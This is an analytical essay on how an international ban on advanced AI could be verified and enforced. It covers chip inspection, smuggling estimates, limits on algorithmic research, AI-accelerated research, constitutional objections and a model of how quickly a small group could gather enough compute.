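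Another approach is to have data centre operators record what each chip did and for how long. Inspectors then re-run a random sample of the recorded work on other computers and check whether the results match. Sampling is effective because a large training run consists of very many separate computations. If inspectors re-run one computation in a thousand, the chance that they miss all of *k* false entries is 0.999^*k*. That is 37% for a thousand false entries, 5% for three thousand and less than 1% for five thousand.

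Inspectors must trust the computers that re-run the work to give genuine results, and the operator must trust them not to leak its secrets. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". MIRI's working draft, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, outlines a system that engineers could fit to existing data centres. It would record enough evidence to identify each pass of data through a model and show which chip processed it and when. Several different trusted computers would then repeat samples of the work.

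The system would also wipe the chips' memory from time to time, so that an operator could not build up the results of hidden work there. Wiping memory in a provable way is still at an early stage. In a first test by the engineering company Amodo Design, a provable wipe of one rack took about 24 hours, and more than 100 terabytes apparently remained unwiped.

A third possibility is to put a secure processor beside each AI chip to monitor or restrict its work, inside a casing that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, then add it to existing chips. They were less hopeful about methods that infer a chip's activity from outside signs such as its power consumption, because a determined government would try to mislead the inspectors.

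Any inspection method will leave some computing work unverified, and inspectors have to show that this work is too small to break the rules. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a looser system, in which companies log their compute by purpose and publish audited totals. Dean and Larsen believe auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. That might be accurate enough to slow companies down, which is the proposal's aim, but it would be much too loose for a ban. Six per cent of a data centre with 100,000 H100s is 6,000 chips, which could reach the draft treaty's 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about four days.

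Designers would probably combine several methods so that the system still worked if one failed. Physical inspection is ready now, and location reporting is in limited use. Scher and Thiergart wrote that the vast majority of the other methods needed years of research and development, although giving inspectors more physical access could often make up for missing technology. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that a consortium coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre, which suggests that no complete system exists yet.

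### Searching for undeclared sites

The methods above apply to chips that inspectors know about. To find the others, Scher and colleagues would have intelligence agencies and domestic police look for unusual electricity use and trace purchases through the supply chain. Their plan also relies on whistleblowers and on challenge inspections, in which inspectors demand entry to a suspected site. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well, because governments have long experience with both. Such programmes could also expose forbidden research that needs little hardware.

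An imposed ban would depend much more on intelligence gathering, since inspectors could not count on being let in. IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop and use ways to monitor compute without the other country's help, which suggests they do not yet have all the tools they need. Scher and Thiergart conclude that verification is probably feasible for many agreements, but only with some participation from the countries under inspection.

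They do mention a situation closer to an imposed ban, in which strong export controls and very strong cybersecurity preserve the American lead in AI. The United States might then be able to control all frontier development through domestic law, without an international agreement. They say this would hold "at least in the short term", but a permanent ban enforced this way would require a permanent lead.

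### How much would escape

The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed estimates. It estimates that the American and Chinese governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. In its research on covert projects, the team assumed that China began diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both the diversion and the American effort to stop it were competent. It estimated with 80% confidence that China could then acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI-relevant compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The 1.5% of existing chips that the governments couldn't trace is close to the pessimistic end of that range.

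The median estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, about 0.75% of the roughly 200 million that Plan A has in the world at the start of 2029. This is the amount before any later detection. In the story, the covert project has about 500,000.

Inspecting 99% of the world's AI compute would not by itself put a dangerous training run out of reach, because the remaining 1% could still make a very large computer. If someone could run 1.5 million H100-equivalents together at half speed, the chips would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about a day and a half, which is as much training compute as most of Anthropic's 2026 models received. Having the chips would not guarantee success, because the project would also need power, skilled researchers and years of secrecy.

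The AI Futures Project finds the estimates acceptable because a covert project would fall far behind the open ones. Its best guess is that a tenfold cut in research compute would slow the intelligence explosion, in which AIs speed up their own improvement, by a factor of six, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. In Plan A, about half of the 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research. If each further tenfold cut had the same effect, a covert project with 1.5 million chips would progress about 26 times more slowly than the open projects, with a range of 10 to 44.

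That reassurance is weaker under a permanent ban. Progress that would take the open industry two years would take the covert project about 50 years on the central estimate, with an interval of 20 to 90 years. Plan A needs its open projects to stay ahead for only a decade. Under a permanent ban there would be no open projects, so the covert one could take the 50 years. But it would have to replace its chips several times and could not copy new methods from open research. These might well be its greatest difficulties, and an enforcer who controlled the factories could make replacing the chips much harder.

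### What chip smuggling shows

Since 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and investigative reporting provide evidence of nearly 300,000, so if the median is right, there is no public evidence for more than half of the smuggled compute.

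The smuggling has not stopped. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, company data and Southeast Asian trade data to identify three routes by which restricted chips probably still reach Chinese users. One involves an importer of $4.6 billion worth of chips that American officials were already examining. Faisal (2026), in *China's Spy Agency Ran a Secret Two-Year Campaign*, summarises a *New York Times* report that China's Ministry of State Security has spent at least two years helping Chinese companies obtain restricted chips.

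Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he now believes that smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips, PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (December 2026). He also maintained that Nvidia had broken no trade laws. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary on the testimony, puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese hands at $10 billion. That would buy roughly 250,000 to 330,000 H100s at $30,000 to $40,000 each, which is close to the number for which Epoch AI found evidence. If Huang is right on both points, a manufacturer can obey the law and still lose track of hundreds of thousands of its chips.

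These losses seem to be larger than Plan A allows for. If the world's stock of chips doubled every year to reach Plan A's 200 million at the start of 2029, it would have been 25 million at the end of 2025. The 660,000 smuggled chips would then be 2.6% of the total, nearly twice the top of the range for a covert project. The doubling rate is an assumption, but the smuggled chips would fall within the range only if the stock at the end of 2025 was above 47 million.

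The comparison is unfair to Plan A in some ways. The smugglers had several years, while diverters would have only one under Plan A. American companies could also legally sell the same chips to most of the world, so smugglers could divert them from many places, and until recently few of the chips reported their location. Under a treaty, the Chinese government would help count chips, and would have to either declare the smuggled ones with the rest or hide them from inspectors inside its own territory.

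An imposed ban would have none of that help. Governments subject to it would have at least as much reason to acquire chips secretly as the Ministry of State Security has now, and probably only the threat of force would persuade them to declare any chips.

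## Why would inspection have to reach software and researchers?

Algorithms and data could keep improving even if inspectors accurately counted every chip in the world. Scher and colleagues therefore limit research as well as hardware in their draft treaty, and think neither limit would work without the other.

AI methods improve a little every year, and occasionally a single advance improves them a great deal. The transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result about 7.2-fold, by one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. After another jump of that size, a training run at the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would match a run of 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP with today's methods, which is more compute than was used to train DeepSeek-R1. Inspectors who monitored only chips would see a legal training run. An entirely different approach to AI, perhaps one modelled on the brain, might need so little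 compute that limits on chips wouldn't affect it.

The draft would restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training over many small sites, more efficient AI chips, and new ways of making them. Governments could not fund, publish or teach the prohibited work. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal, and an international body would decide which research was prohibited.

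That boundary would be hard to police. A critic of Plan A, which also tries to slow algorithmic progress, imagined an Indian company publishing a paper on training data that made its AI smoother to use. In this scenario, a lenient regulator had approved the work. Academics then noticed that the model also seemed slightly cleverer, although standard tests did not show it, and the paper was too vague to explain why.

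### How much compute a new idea needs

Inspectors who checked only hardware would miss some AI research, because not all of it requires thousands of chips. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett used the original paper for each innovation to estimate how much computation the experiments took and how fast the hardware was. About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. The draft treaty would let anyone keep 16 without monitoring.

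The transformer's inventors, for example, used one machine with eight older chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100. All the training in their paper came to about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so one H100 running at half speed could repeat it in about a day. Another nine of the 36 innovations took hardly any computation, in many cases because they did the same arithmetic more efficiently and could be tested without training a whole model. Some of these nine still needed a lot of hardware. The work on ZeRO, a way of dividing a model among many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

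Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But the estimates leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, and anything companies invented but kept secret. The hardware used to develop innovations has also been roughly doubling in speed every year. If that continued, the median innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s, and a cluster of that size would be much easier to find. Researchers under a ban would have a strong reason to reverse the trend by running smaller experiments and stopping unpromising ones sooner.

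Evidence also suggests that small groups would gain much less from new methods than large groups would. By one widely cited estimate, better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements from small models to measure how much compute each one saved. They could account for a total gain of less than a hundredfold at that scale.

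Most of the remaining gain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, and from a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data. Both changes help more as models grow. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The figures for the largest models are extrapolations, since the biggest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters.

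If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a hidden project with a few chips could not exploit most new ideas fully, but it could still discover them. The transformer, the most important advance they studied, came from experiments on a single machine. But the project might not recognise what it had found. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites two senior Google researchers who report that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones. A serious group would eventually want a bigger cluster to test its ideas, which would give inspectors a better chance of catching it.

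This protection might weaken under a long ban. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that recent algorithms may favour large scale because developers were buying more compute every year and looked for methods that would use it. People with only small clusters would look for methods that work well at small scale. Chip restrictions have already coincided with large reductions in training compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on better chips for a model that was no stronger. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure. Even if it is correct, sixteen of DeepSeek's chips would have needed about 20 years for the same run.

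Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of eight H100s in the world, so inspectors trying to stop research on such clusters would have to pay attention to the researchers.

### Twenty-eight ways to check

Scher asks how governments that had signed the draft treaty could verify a ban on research, but doesn't decide exactly what the ban should cover. There are three kinds of violator to worry about. A government might run a secret, well-guarded project with its own data centre. An established company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, well known to inspectors and generally law-abiding, might do forbidden work alongside its legal business. Academics and others with few resources might continue banned research out of conviction, making slow progress unless they found a completely new approach.

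| What the checks apply to | Number | Examples, with the nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Paid whistleblowers (US financial regulation); interviews with researchers (the Chemical Weapons Convention); sting operations (drug and terrorism policing) |
| Organisations that declare themselves | 12 | Resident auditors (US nuclear plants); review before publication (nuclear weapons research); secured workplaces (rooms for classified work) |
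| Declared chips | 5 | Filters on what AI models are asked and answer (AI companies' own misuse filters); lists of approved models (copy protection on films and software) |
| The spread of models and knowledge | 3 | Controls on AIs that can do AI research (export controls on hacking software); secrecy for algorithms (nuclear secrecy) |

Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective ways to find covert projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar scheme for AI could offer asylum to informants and their families. Investigators could also pretend to recruit for a secret project to see who would join. Lie detectors are a weaker option. The CIA requires its staff to take lie detector tests, but scientists have not established that the tests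 are reliable for screening, so a suspicious result could only justify further investigation.

Inspectors would have much better access to companies that had declared themselves. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors full-time at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and inspectors could work inside AI companies the same way. Researchers might have to work in secured rooms without their phones, on computers that recorded what they did. They would register their plans in advance and submit their results for review before publishing. For these companies, Scher prefers to have an AI read all their code and report only suspected violations to the inspectors, which would protect trade secrets. The inspectors would still have to make sure the AI saw all the code and that nobody could trick it.

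Checks on known chips could also catch people who had done their research elsewhere. A covert group might develop a new method on a small hidden cluster and then want a large one to use it on. If inspectors reviewed the code for every big training run, they could look for methods that nobody had published before the ban. Scher considers such reviews especially valuable, which fits the finding that the most important methods help mainly at large scale. The reviews would not catch a government using a large hidden data centre, which Scher regards as the most difficult problem.

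The last group of checks would keep dangerous models and knowledge from spreading. For example, a treaty could limit code to 5% of a new model's training data and require the model to score poorly on tests of AI research. But evaluators cannot yet establish the upper limit of what a model can do, so a low score would not prove that the model was harmless.

Seventeen of the 28 methods apply to declared organisations or chips, so they would be of little use under an imposed ban. Informers might also be harder to find, because they would be helping a foreign power against their own country rather than upholding promises their country made in a treaty. Scher is uncertain how easy verification would be even under a treaty.

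### How many people the inspectors would follow

Relatively few people can advance the most capable AI systems, roughly between thousands and tens of thousands by Scher's estimate. In the draft treaty, Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and report a common belief that only a few hundred of them are critical. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. Many more people have some relevant knowledge, including about a million employees of the main chip companies and perhaps tens of millions with basic technical training in AI.

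The draft would have inspectors interview people who used to do restricted research and track where they work. Governments could also pay these researchers to do other work. From 1994, the International Science and Technology Center helped keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs so they would be less tempted to sell their skills to countries seeking weapons.

Most researchers would probably stop once the work became a crime. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but calls this figure informal and speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement. If 30,000 people do such work now, the remaining effort would equal the work of 300 to 3,000 people. The DeepSeek-V3 paper lists 199 authors, so even 300 people could staff a capable laboratory if one government gathered them in one place. They would be much less dangerous if they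 were scattered among universities and private homes.

The estimate also assumes that each country punishes its own violators. Under an imposed ban, some governments might fund the research and protect the people doing it, so research effort could fall much less than estimated.

### When AIs do the research

All these figures assume that people do most of the work, which is becoming less true. The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying internal data at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively estimates that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

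Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the tests, and the figure falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Still, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is about twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much.

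This undermines an assumption in the draft treaty. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing AIs did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing superintelligence research, so inspectors could focus on preventing new training. If existing models can do useful research, inspectors also have to check how people use them. Scher proposes filters to scan requests and answers on monitored chips, but users could disguise their work, and the filters would miss anyone running a model on unmonitored hardware.

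Automation would also make informers less useful. If each member of a secret project had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, a project with 200 people would have an 87% chance of exposure, but one with ten people and thousands of AI workers would have only a 10% chance. Interviews, job records and lie detectors would also become less useful because fewer people would be involved. Scher points out that AI systems, especially those small enough to run on consumer hardware, are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers. The one advantage for inspectors is that monitoring an AI's work raises fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring a person's.

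### Models that are already public

Some of these potential AI researchers are already beyond anyone's control. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long ago the best publicly available closed models had matched the scores of today's best open-weight models. On 3 December 2026, the gap was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model. The true gap could be larger, because companies may have had stronger unreleased models.

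By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro matches a model that Anthropic released at the start of September, during METR's study. Kimi may not speed up research as much, because Raschka's comparison uses a general index of capability, and Anthropic's researchers also have unreleased models and a great deal of compute. But a ban today would leave the public with a model only about three months behind the best one on sale, and a later ban would probably leave it with a stronger one.

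Running such a model still takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). If compression reduces each parameter to half a byte, the model takes up 1.5 terabytes. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored, have about 1.3 terabytes of fast memory in total, slightly too little to run the model at full speed. That small margin could disappear, because some chips have more memory for the same computing speed and smaller models keep improving.

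Searching for the model files would be hopeless because 1.5 terabytes fits on an ordinary hard drive. A pivotal act that destroyed every AI chip would leave those drives intact, and anyone who later rebuilt a cluster could immediately use the old models for AI research. An enforcer could control these models only by controlling the hardware they run on, so their release makes finding small clusters more important.

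### Freedom of inquiry

A ban on research would limit what people may study, write and teach. It would also hamper safety researchers, who need to understand and discuss the methods they are trying to make safe. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but argue that preventing superintelligence requires it.

In the United States, such a ban would face a serious constitutional challenge. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that researchers write and discuss, but not a model's weights. If the government classified AI research as secret and enforced the rule, it would be forbidding speech in advance, which courts presume is unconstitutional unless publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The government failed that test in 1971, when it tried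 to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher note that AI's destructive power, unlike the atomic bomb's, has not yet been demonstrated.

Supporters of a ban reply that governments already restrict research on weapons. Under the "born secret" doctrine, which dates from the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about the design of nuclear weapons is classified from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out without seeing government papers. Physicists began keeping such secrets voluntarily before the government required it. In 1940 they withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong, turned to heavy water instead, and never obtained enough of it.

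The born secret doctrine has had one direct test in court. In 1979 a magazine called *The Progressive* planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, and the government asked a judge to stop it. The judge agreed, reasoning that free speech could not extend to information that might destroy the right to life. The order did not keep the information secret, because another newspaper published a letter containing similar material, and the government then dropped the case. No higher court decided whether the doctrine is constitutional.

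The leak did little visible harm, because a bomb also needs rare materials and large factories. Mark and Scher compare chips to those materials and algorithms to nuclear science. But the comparison supports a research ban less than it seems to, because the ban is partly meant to keep chip controls from becoming useless. If somebody leaked a method for training an AGI on sixteen chips, inspectors would have no scarce material like plutonium to guard.

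Encryption may be a closer precedent, since anyone with an ordinary computer can use it. The United States controlled encryption as a weapon until 1996. A researcher named Bernstein persuaded a federal court that requiring a licence to publish his encryption program violated his freedom of speech. The government ended the case before the Supreme Court could rule, so the law remains unsettled.

Plan A tries to avoid this conflict. Kokotajlo says that its rules mostly concern the use of giant clusters, and that developers must publish their ideas. Publication would reduce what companies gain from secret discoveries and let each country see what the others were working on. A critic objected that somebody might then publish a method efficient enough to produce a superhuman AI on modest hardware. A permanent ban that allowed free publication would run that risk indefinitely.

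Whatever the courts allowed, the monitoring could be abused. Scher warns that bad actors could use it for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that even well-meaning officials could do harm by applying it badly. Whistleblower schemes carry little of this risk, but other kinds of monitoring would need extremely careful safeguards. Scher and colleagues answer that the alternative is worse, because without a treaty perhaps one to ten people would end up controlling a superintelligence. That answer assumes the ban arrives before anyone has such power. After a pivotal act, the people monitoring the world's researchers might already control the most powerful AI.

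## Does the burden grow the longer the ban lasts?

A ban on AGI forbids a capability, but inspectors mostly look at hardware, and a given capability requires less hardware as methods improve. Chips also get cheaper, so each year a small group can buy more computing power without attracting attention. To enforce the same ban, inspectors would have to examine smaller and smaller projects. They might start with governments and large companies, then add universities and small firms, and eventually reach private homes.

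### When a small group could do it

Suppose that training a forbidden AI takes *C* FLOP today, and that a group can gather *U* FLOP without inspectors noticing. Every year, better methods divide the compute needed by *a*, and the compute that the group can gather grows by a factor of *h*. After *t* years the AI needs *C*/*a*^*t*, and the group has *U* × *h*^*t*. These are equal when (*a* × *h*)^*t* = *C*/*U*, so the gap closes after *T* years, where ln is the natural logarithm:

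*T* = ln(*C*/*U*) / ln(*a* × *h*)

For illustration, let *C* be 10²⁷ FLOP. Nobody knows how much computation an AGI would need, but this is about twice the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run for which Epoch AI gives a figure. Let *U* be 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, the amount that 16 H100s, the most the draft treaty leaves unmonitored, could perform in a year at half speed. The forbidden run would then need 4,000 times as much computation as the group could do in a year, or about 63,000 H100s running for a year at the same speed.

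The answer depends much more on how fast methods and chips improve than on *C*. If together they improve 15-fold a year, a forbidden AI that needs ten times as much compute as estimated arrives only ten months later.

### How fast methods and chips improve

The rate for chips is fairly well known. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in the performance that a dollar buys at 49% a year since 2023, so *h* is about 1.49. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* gives a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The estimate uses manufacturers' specified speeds and the prices that big customers pay. A small secret buyer would get lower speeds and pay higher prices.

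Using this figure for *h* assumes that money limits what a group can hide. The draft treaty sets its limit by performance, so the limit would not rise as chips improved. But a future chip with the performance of 16 H100s might cost no more than one H100 does now and fit in a desktop computer, which would make the limit much harder for inspectors to enforce.

The rate for methods is much less certain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates between threefold and fourfold a year. One comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and another from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which measured the cost of running models, not training them. Later estimates are higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the researcher Anson Ho reviews the evidence and guesses about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. He speaks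 for himself, not for Epoch, and says his guess could change from day to day. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher gets 60-fold with one way of weighting the data, but his overall guess is 20-fold.

The table shows how many years the 4,000-fold gap would last for different values of *a*. The last two rows assume that research effort falls to a tenth and that the logarithm of *a* falls in proportion. Tenfold progress would then take ten years instead of one.

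| | *a* = 2 | *a* = 3 | *a* = 10 | *a* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and chips both improve as now | 7.6 | 5.5 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Chips stop improving | 12 | 7.5 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Research falls to a tenth | 18 | 16 | 13 | 10 |
| Research falls to a tenth and chips stop improving | 120 | 75 | 36 | 21 |

Under Ho's central estimate, the gap closes in about three years if nobody restrains research. Stopping chips from improving, with no other restriction, would add only six months. But once research has slowed to a tenth of its unrestrained pace, better chips account for more than 60% of the remaining progress, and stopping their improvement would add 23 years. An enforcer who had banned research would therefore have a strong reason to restrict chip design next.

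A tenth is the cautious end of Scher's guess about how much research would continue if it became a crime. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A expected less from regulation, doubting that governments could slow progress in methods by more than a factor of two. If research only halved, the gap would close in about five years.

### Why the estimate could be wrong

The formula would predict too short a time if measured progress in methods overstates what a hidden group could achieve. Some of that progress comes from distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for about 3% of the training compute. If only the enforcer had an AGI, a rival would have to steal it or gain access to its answers before distillation could help.

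Large-scale training has also contributed to efficiency gains. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important methods save more compute in larger runs. Developers may therefore have gained much of their efficiency by using a few good ideas at ever greater scale, and a ban would stop that growth in scale. Ho notes that their results imply a gain of only 2.23-fold a year for runs of 10²³ FLOP, well below his own best guess. He thinks better data and larger scale both matter, but he isn't convinced by the numbers.

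The formula also assumes that a reduced research effort would keep producing the same proportional gain every year. In a common model that Ho describes, efficiency depends on all the research ever done, and each doubling of that total multiplies efficiency by a fixed factor. Progress has been steady because research effort kept growing.

Suppose the total had been doubling every year before the ban, and each doubling made methods ten times better. To close a 4,000-fold gap, researchers would have to raise the total to 12 times its starting level. At a tenth of their final pre-ban pace, this would take about 220 years, compared with 36 in the table. If the total had been growing by only half each year, it would take about a century. These growth rates are illustrative, but they show that a lasting cut in research could work much better than the table suggests. The advantage would shrink if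 hidden groups could use AI to expand their research.

Several developments could close the gap sooner. A single advance as large as the transformer, which cut the compute needed 7.2-fold by the draft treaty's estimate, would shorten the 36 years by nearly nine. In the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), a reader raised the possibility of a sudden switch to a brain-like design, and the reply was that radical improvements that work with little compute have been rare. That is somewhat reassuring for a ban lasting a decade, but a permanent ban would give people centuries to find one.

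Groups could also combine their computers. If 100 of them each ran the largest legal cluster and trained one model together, they would have 100 times as much compute, and the 36 years would fall to 16. Scher and Thiergart list both better methods and this kind of distributed training among the core difficulties of verification.

The formula would fail if the compute needed for an AGI could not fall as far as 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, but the human brain is some evidence that the requirement might fall that far. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's research agenda put the brain's computing power at 10¹⁵ operations a second. On that estimate, a brain performs about 6 × 10²³ operations in its first 20 years, which 16 H100s could match in two and a half years. Other estimates differ enormously, and a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped. Still, there is no known reason why the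 requirement must stop falling while it is far above what a small group could gather.

None of this applies to a large covert government project. If China hid 1.5 million H100-equivalents, the AI Futures Project's median estimate for Plan A, the chips could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about two weeks. Inspectors would therefore have to watch governments from the first day, and only the number of others they also had to watch would change over time.

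### Phones and home computers

According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A's designers estimate that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would require linking 5–10% of the world's current phones and computers. The Chinese government might just be able to enlist that many machines, but not in secret. Linking them would also be very inefficient. The largest decentralised training run so far reached about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and it used AI chips rather than ordinary devices.

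The danger grows with the number of devices, because a plotter then needs a smaller share of them. Plan A would have governments act when production reaches about twice its present level. At current growth rates that would happen in the mid-2030s, which leaves roughly a decade before home computers could provide an untracked supply of compute. An economic boom driven by AGI could shorten that time.

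They suggest two remedies. Governments could cap the total and let manufacturers trade permits, which would work like a tax on new devices. Or manufacturers could redesign phone and laptop chips so that people couldn't use them to train AI. Governments could also combine the two by capping only unmodified chips. Scott Alexander, who wrote the Astral Codex Ten article, expects the tax to be brief because manufacturers would switch to the new designs. Nobody would need a licence for a laptop or have to hand one in.

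That seems a modest burden for Plan A, but the 5–10% figure depends on training methods. If they became ten times more efficient, a plotter would need only 0.5–1% of today's devices. With research at a tenth of its present pace, this would take about ten years, around the time production doubled. The plotter would still have to control tens of millions of devices. But after two more tenfold improvements, hundreds of thousands would be enough, and a criminal might manage that by hijacking other people's computers.

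The remedies would also have to last as long as the ban. Redesigning a chip can make it bad only at the calculations that AI training uses today. Rivals would look for training methods that suited the permitted chips, and manufacturers would have to change the design again whenever rivals found one. Plan A assumes that the United States and China both want the rules and can impose them on every large manufacturer. Someone enforcing a ban without the two countries' consent would need control of the same factories.

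If all this failed and anyone could train an AGI at home, inspectors could no longer rely on counting chips. The world would resemble the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which anyone can make a nuclear weapon from common materials.

### Stopping progress in chips and methods

In an online debate about how far inspection would have to go, one side argued that people would be able to train a superintelligence on a laptop within a few decades unless governments drastically restricted their freedom. A participant on the other side thought that society could delay this for more than 100 years. Factories could stop making better chips, and researchers could stop looking for better methods, if either advance was about to force a choice between mass surveillance and disaster. Engineers could use the decades gained to design computers that protected their owners' privacy but would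 not run dangerous programs.

A critic asked why such bans would be easier to pass than a ban on AI data centres, which nobody has achieved. Another thought 10 to 15 years was more realistic than a century. A project would not have to fit on a laptop to escape notice, because a cluster with 100 or 1,000 times a laptop's power would not look much like a data centre. The first participant accepted that methods would improve enough in that time if research continued at its present speed, but denied that research had to continue at that speed. Governments could also stop people from buying a million dollars' worth of advanced AI hardware without watching everyone.

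The critic replied that such hardware is useful for much more than AI. In 15 years, any serious cluster, such as a film studio's animation cluster, might train something better than today's models. The proposed answer was to make powerful chips run only signed code, meaning programs with an approved authority's digital signature. Phones and game consoles already work this way, and most owners don't mind. But those restrictions are commercial choices, and people who dislike them can buy an ordinary computer. Under the proposal, the law would remove that option for powerful chips, and someone would have to decide which programs to approve.

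Research would be harder to freeze than chip design. One participant compared such research to work on enriching uranium with lasers, which physicists have explored since the 1970s. A very cheap method would make it much easier to build nuclear weapons in secret. Yet the participant's former supervisor published a chapter on the techniques in the 1980s without mentioning the danger, and physicists still seem free to invent and publish new kinds of laser. The authorities would probably intervene only if someone tried to build a working enrichment system.

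The advocate of a freeze thought a similar rule would be enough for AI. Computer scientists could work freely in related fields, but officials would intervene if someone tried to publish a way to double the efficiency of training. The advocate was about 85% confident that cutting off industrial-scale investment would suffice without policing independent researchers. An opponent expected this to slow the visible products of research much more than the ideas behind them. Inspectors would then get less warning, because they would have no impressive demonstrations to show how close anyone was to AGI.

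Plan S, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an indefinite halt, relies on a similar freeze. It describes AI research becoming as taboo among computer scientists as human cloning is among biologists, and progress slowing at least tenfold. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* (2026) replies that a tenfold slowdown would take "fairly massive and intrusive AI-assisted surveillance", because the line between legitimate and forbidden research would be much less clear than it is for cloning. It adds that governments would need quite advanced AI to enforce the slowdown, and by the time they had it, there might be little time left for the slowdown to help. An enforcer who already had an AGI would have the AI needed for enforcement, but would also have to start enforcing the ban at once.

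Under the formula, a 4,000-fold gap would last a century only if methods and chips together improved by less than 9% a year. By Ho's estimate, they now improve about 15-fold a year. If chips stopped improving and research fell to 10% of its present level, the gap would last 36 years, or 360 years if research fell to 1%. Both reductions are within Scher's informal range for the effect of criminalising research, so a delay of a century is plausible but far from certain.

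The advocate seems right that a freeze need not mean monitoring everyone, at least at first. Inspectors could enforce most of it in chip factories and large companies, which they would have to visit anyway. But the critics are right that a freeze is a wider ban and needs policing of its own. It would forbid progress that people want for medicine, science and entertainment, and a company that broke it could make a lot of money without building an AGI. Companies in every industry that uses computers would press governments to relax it.

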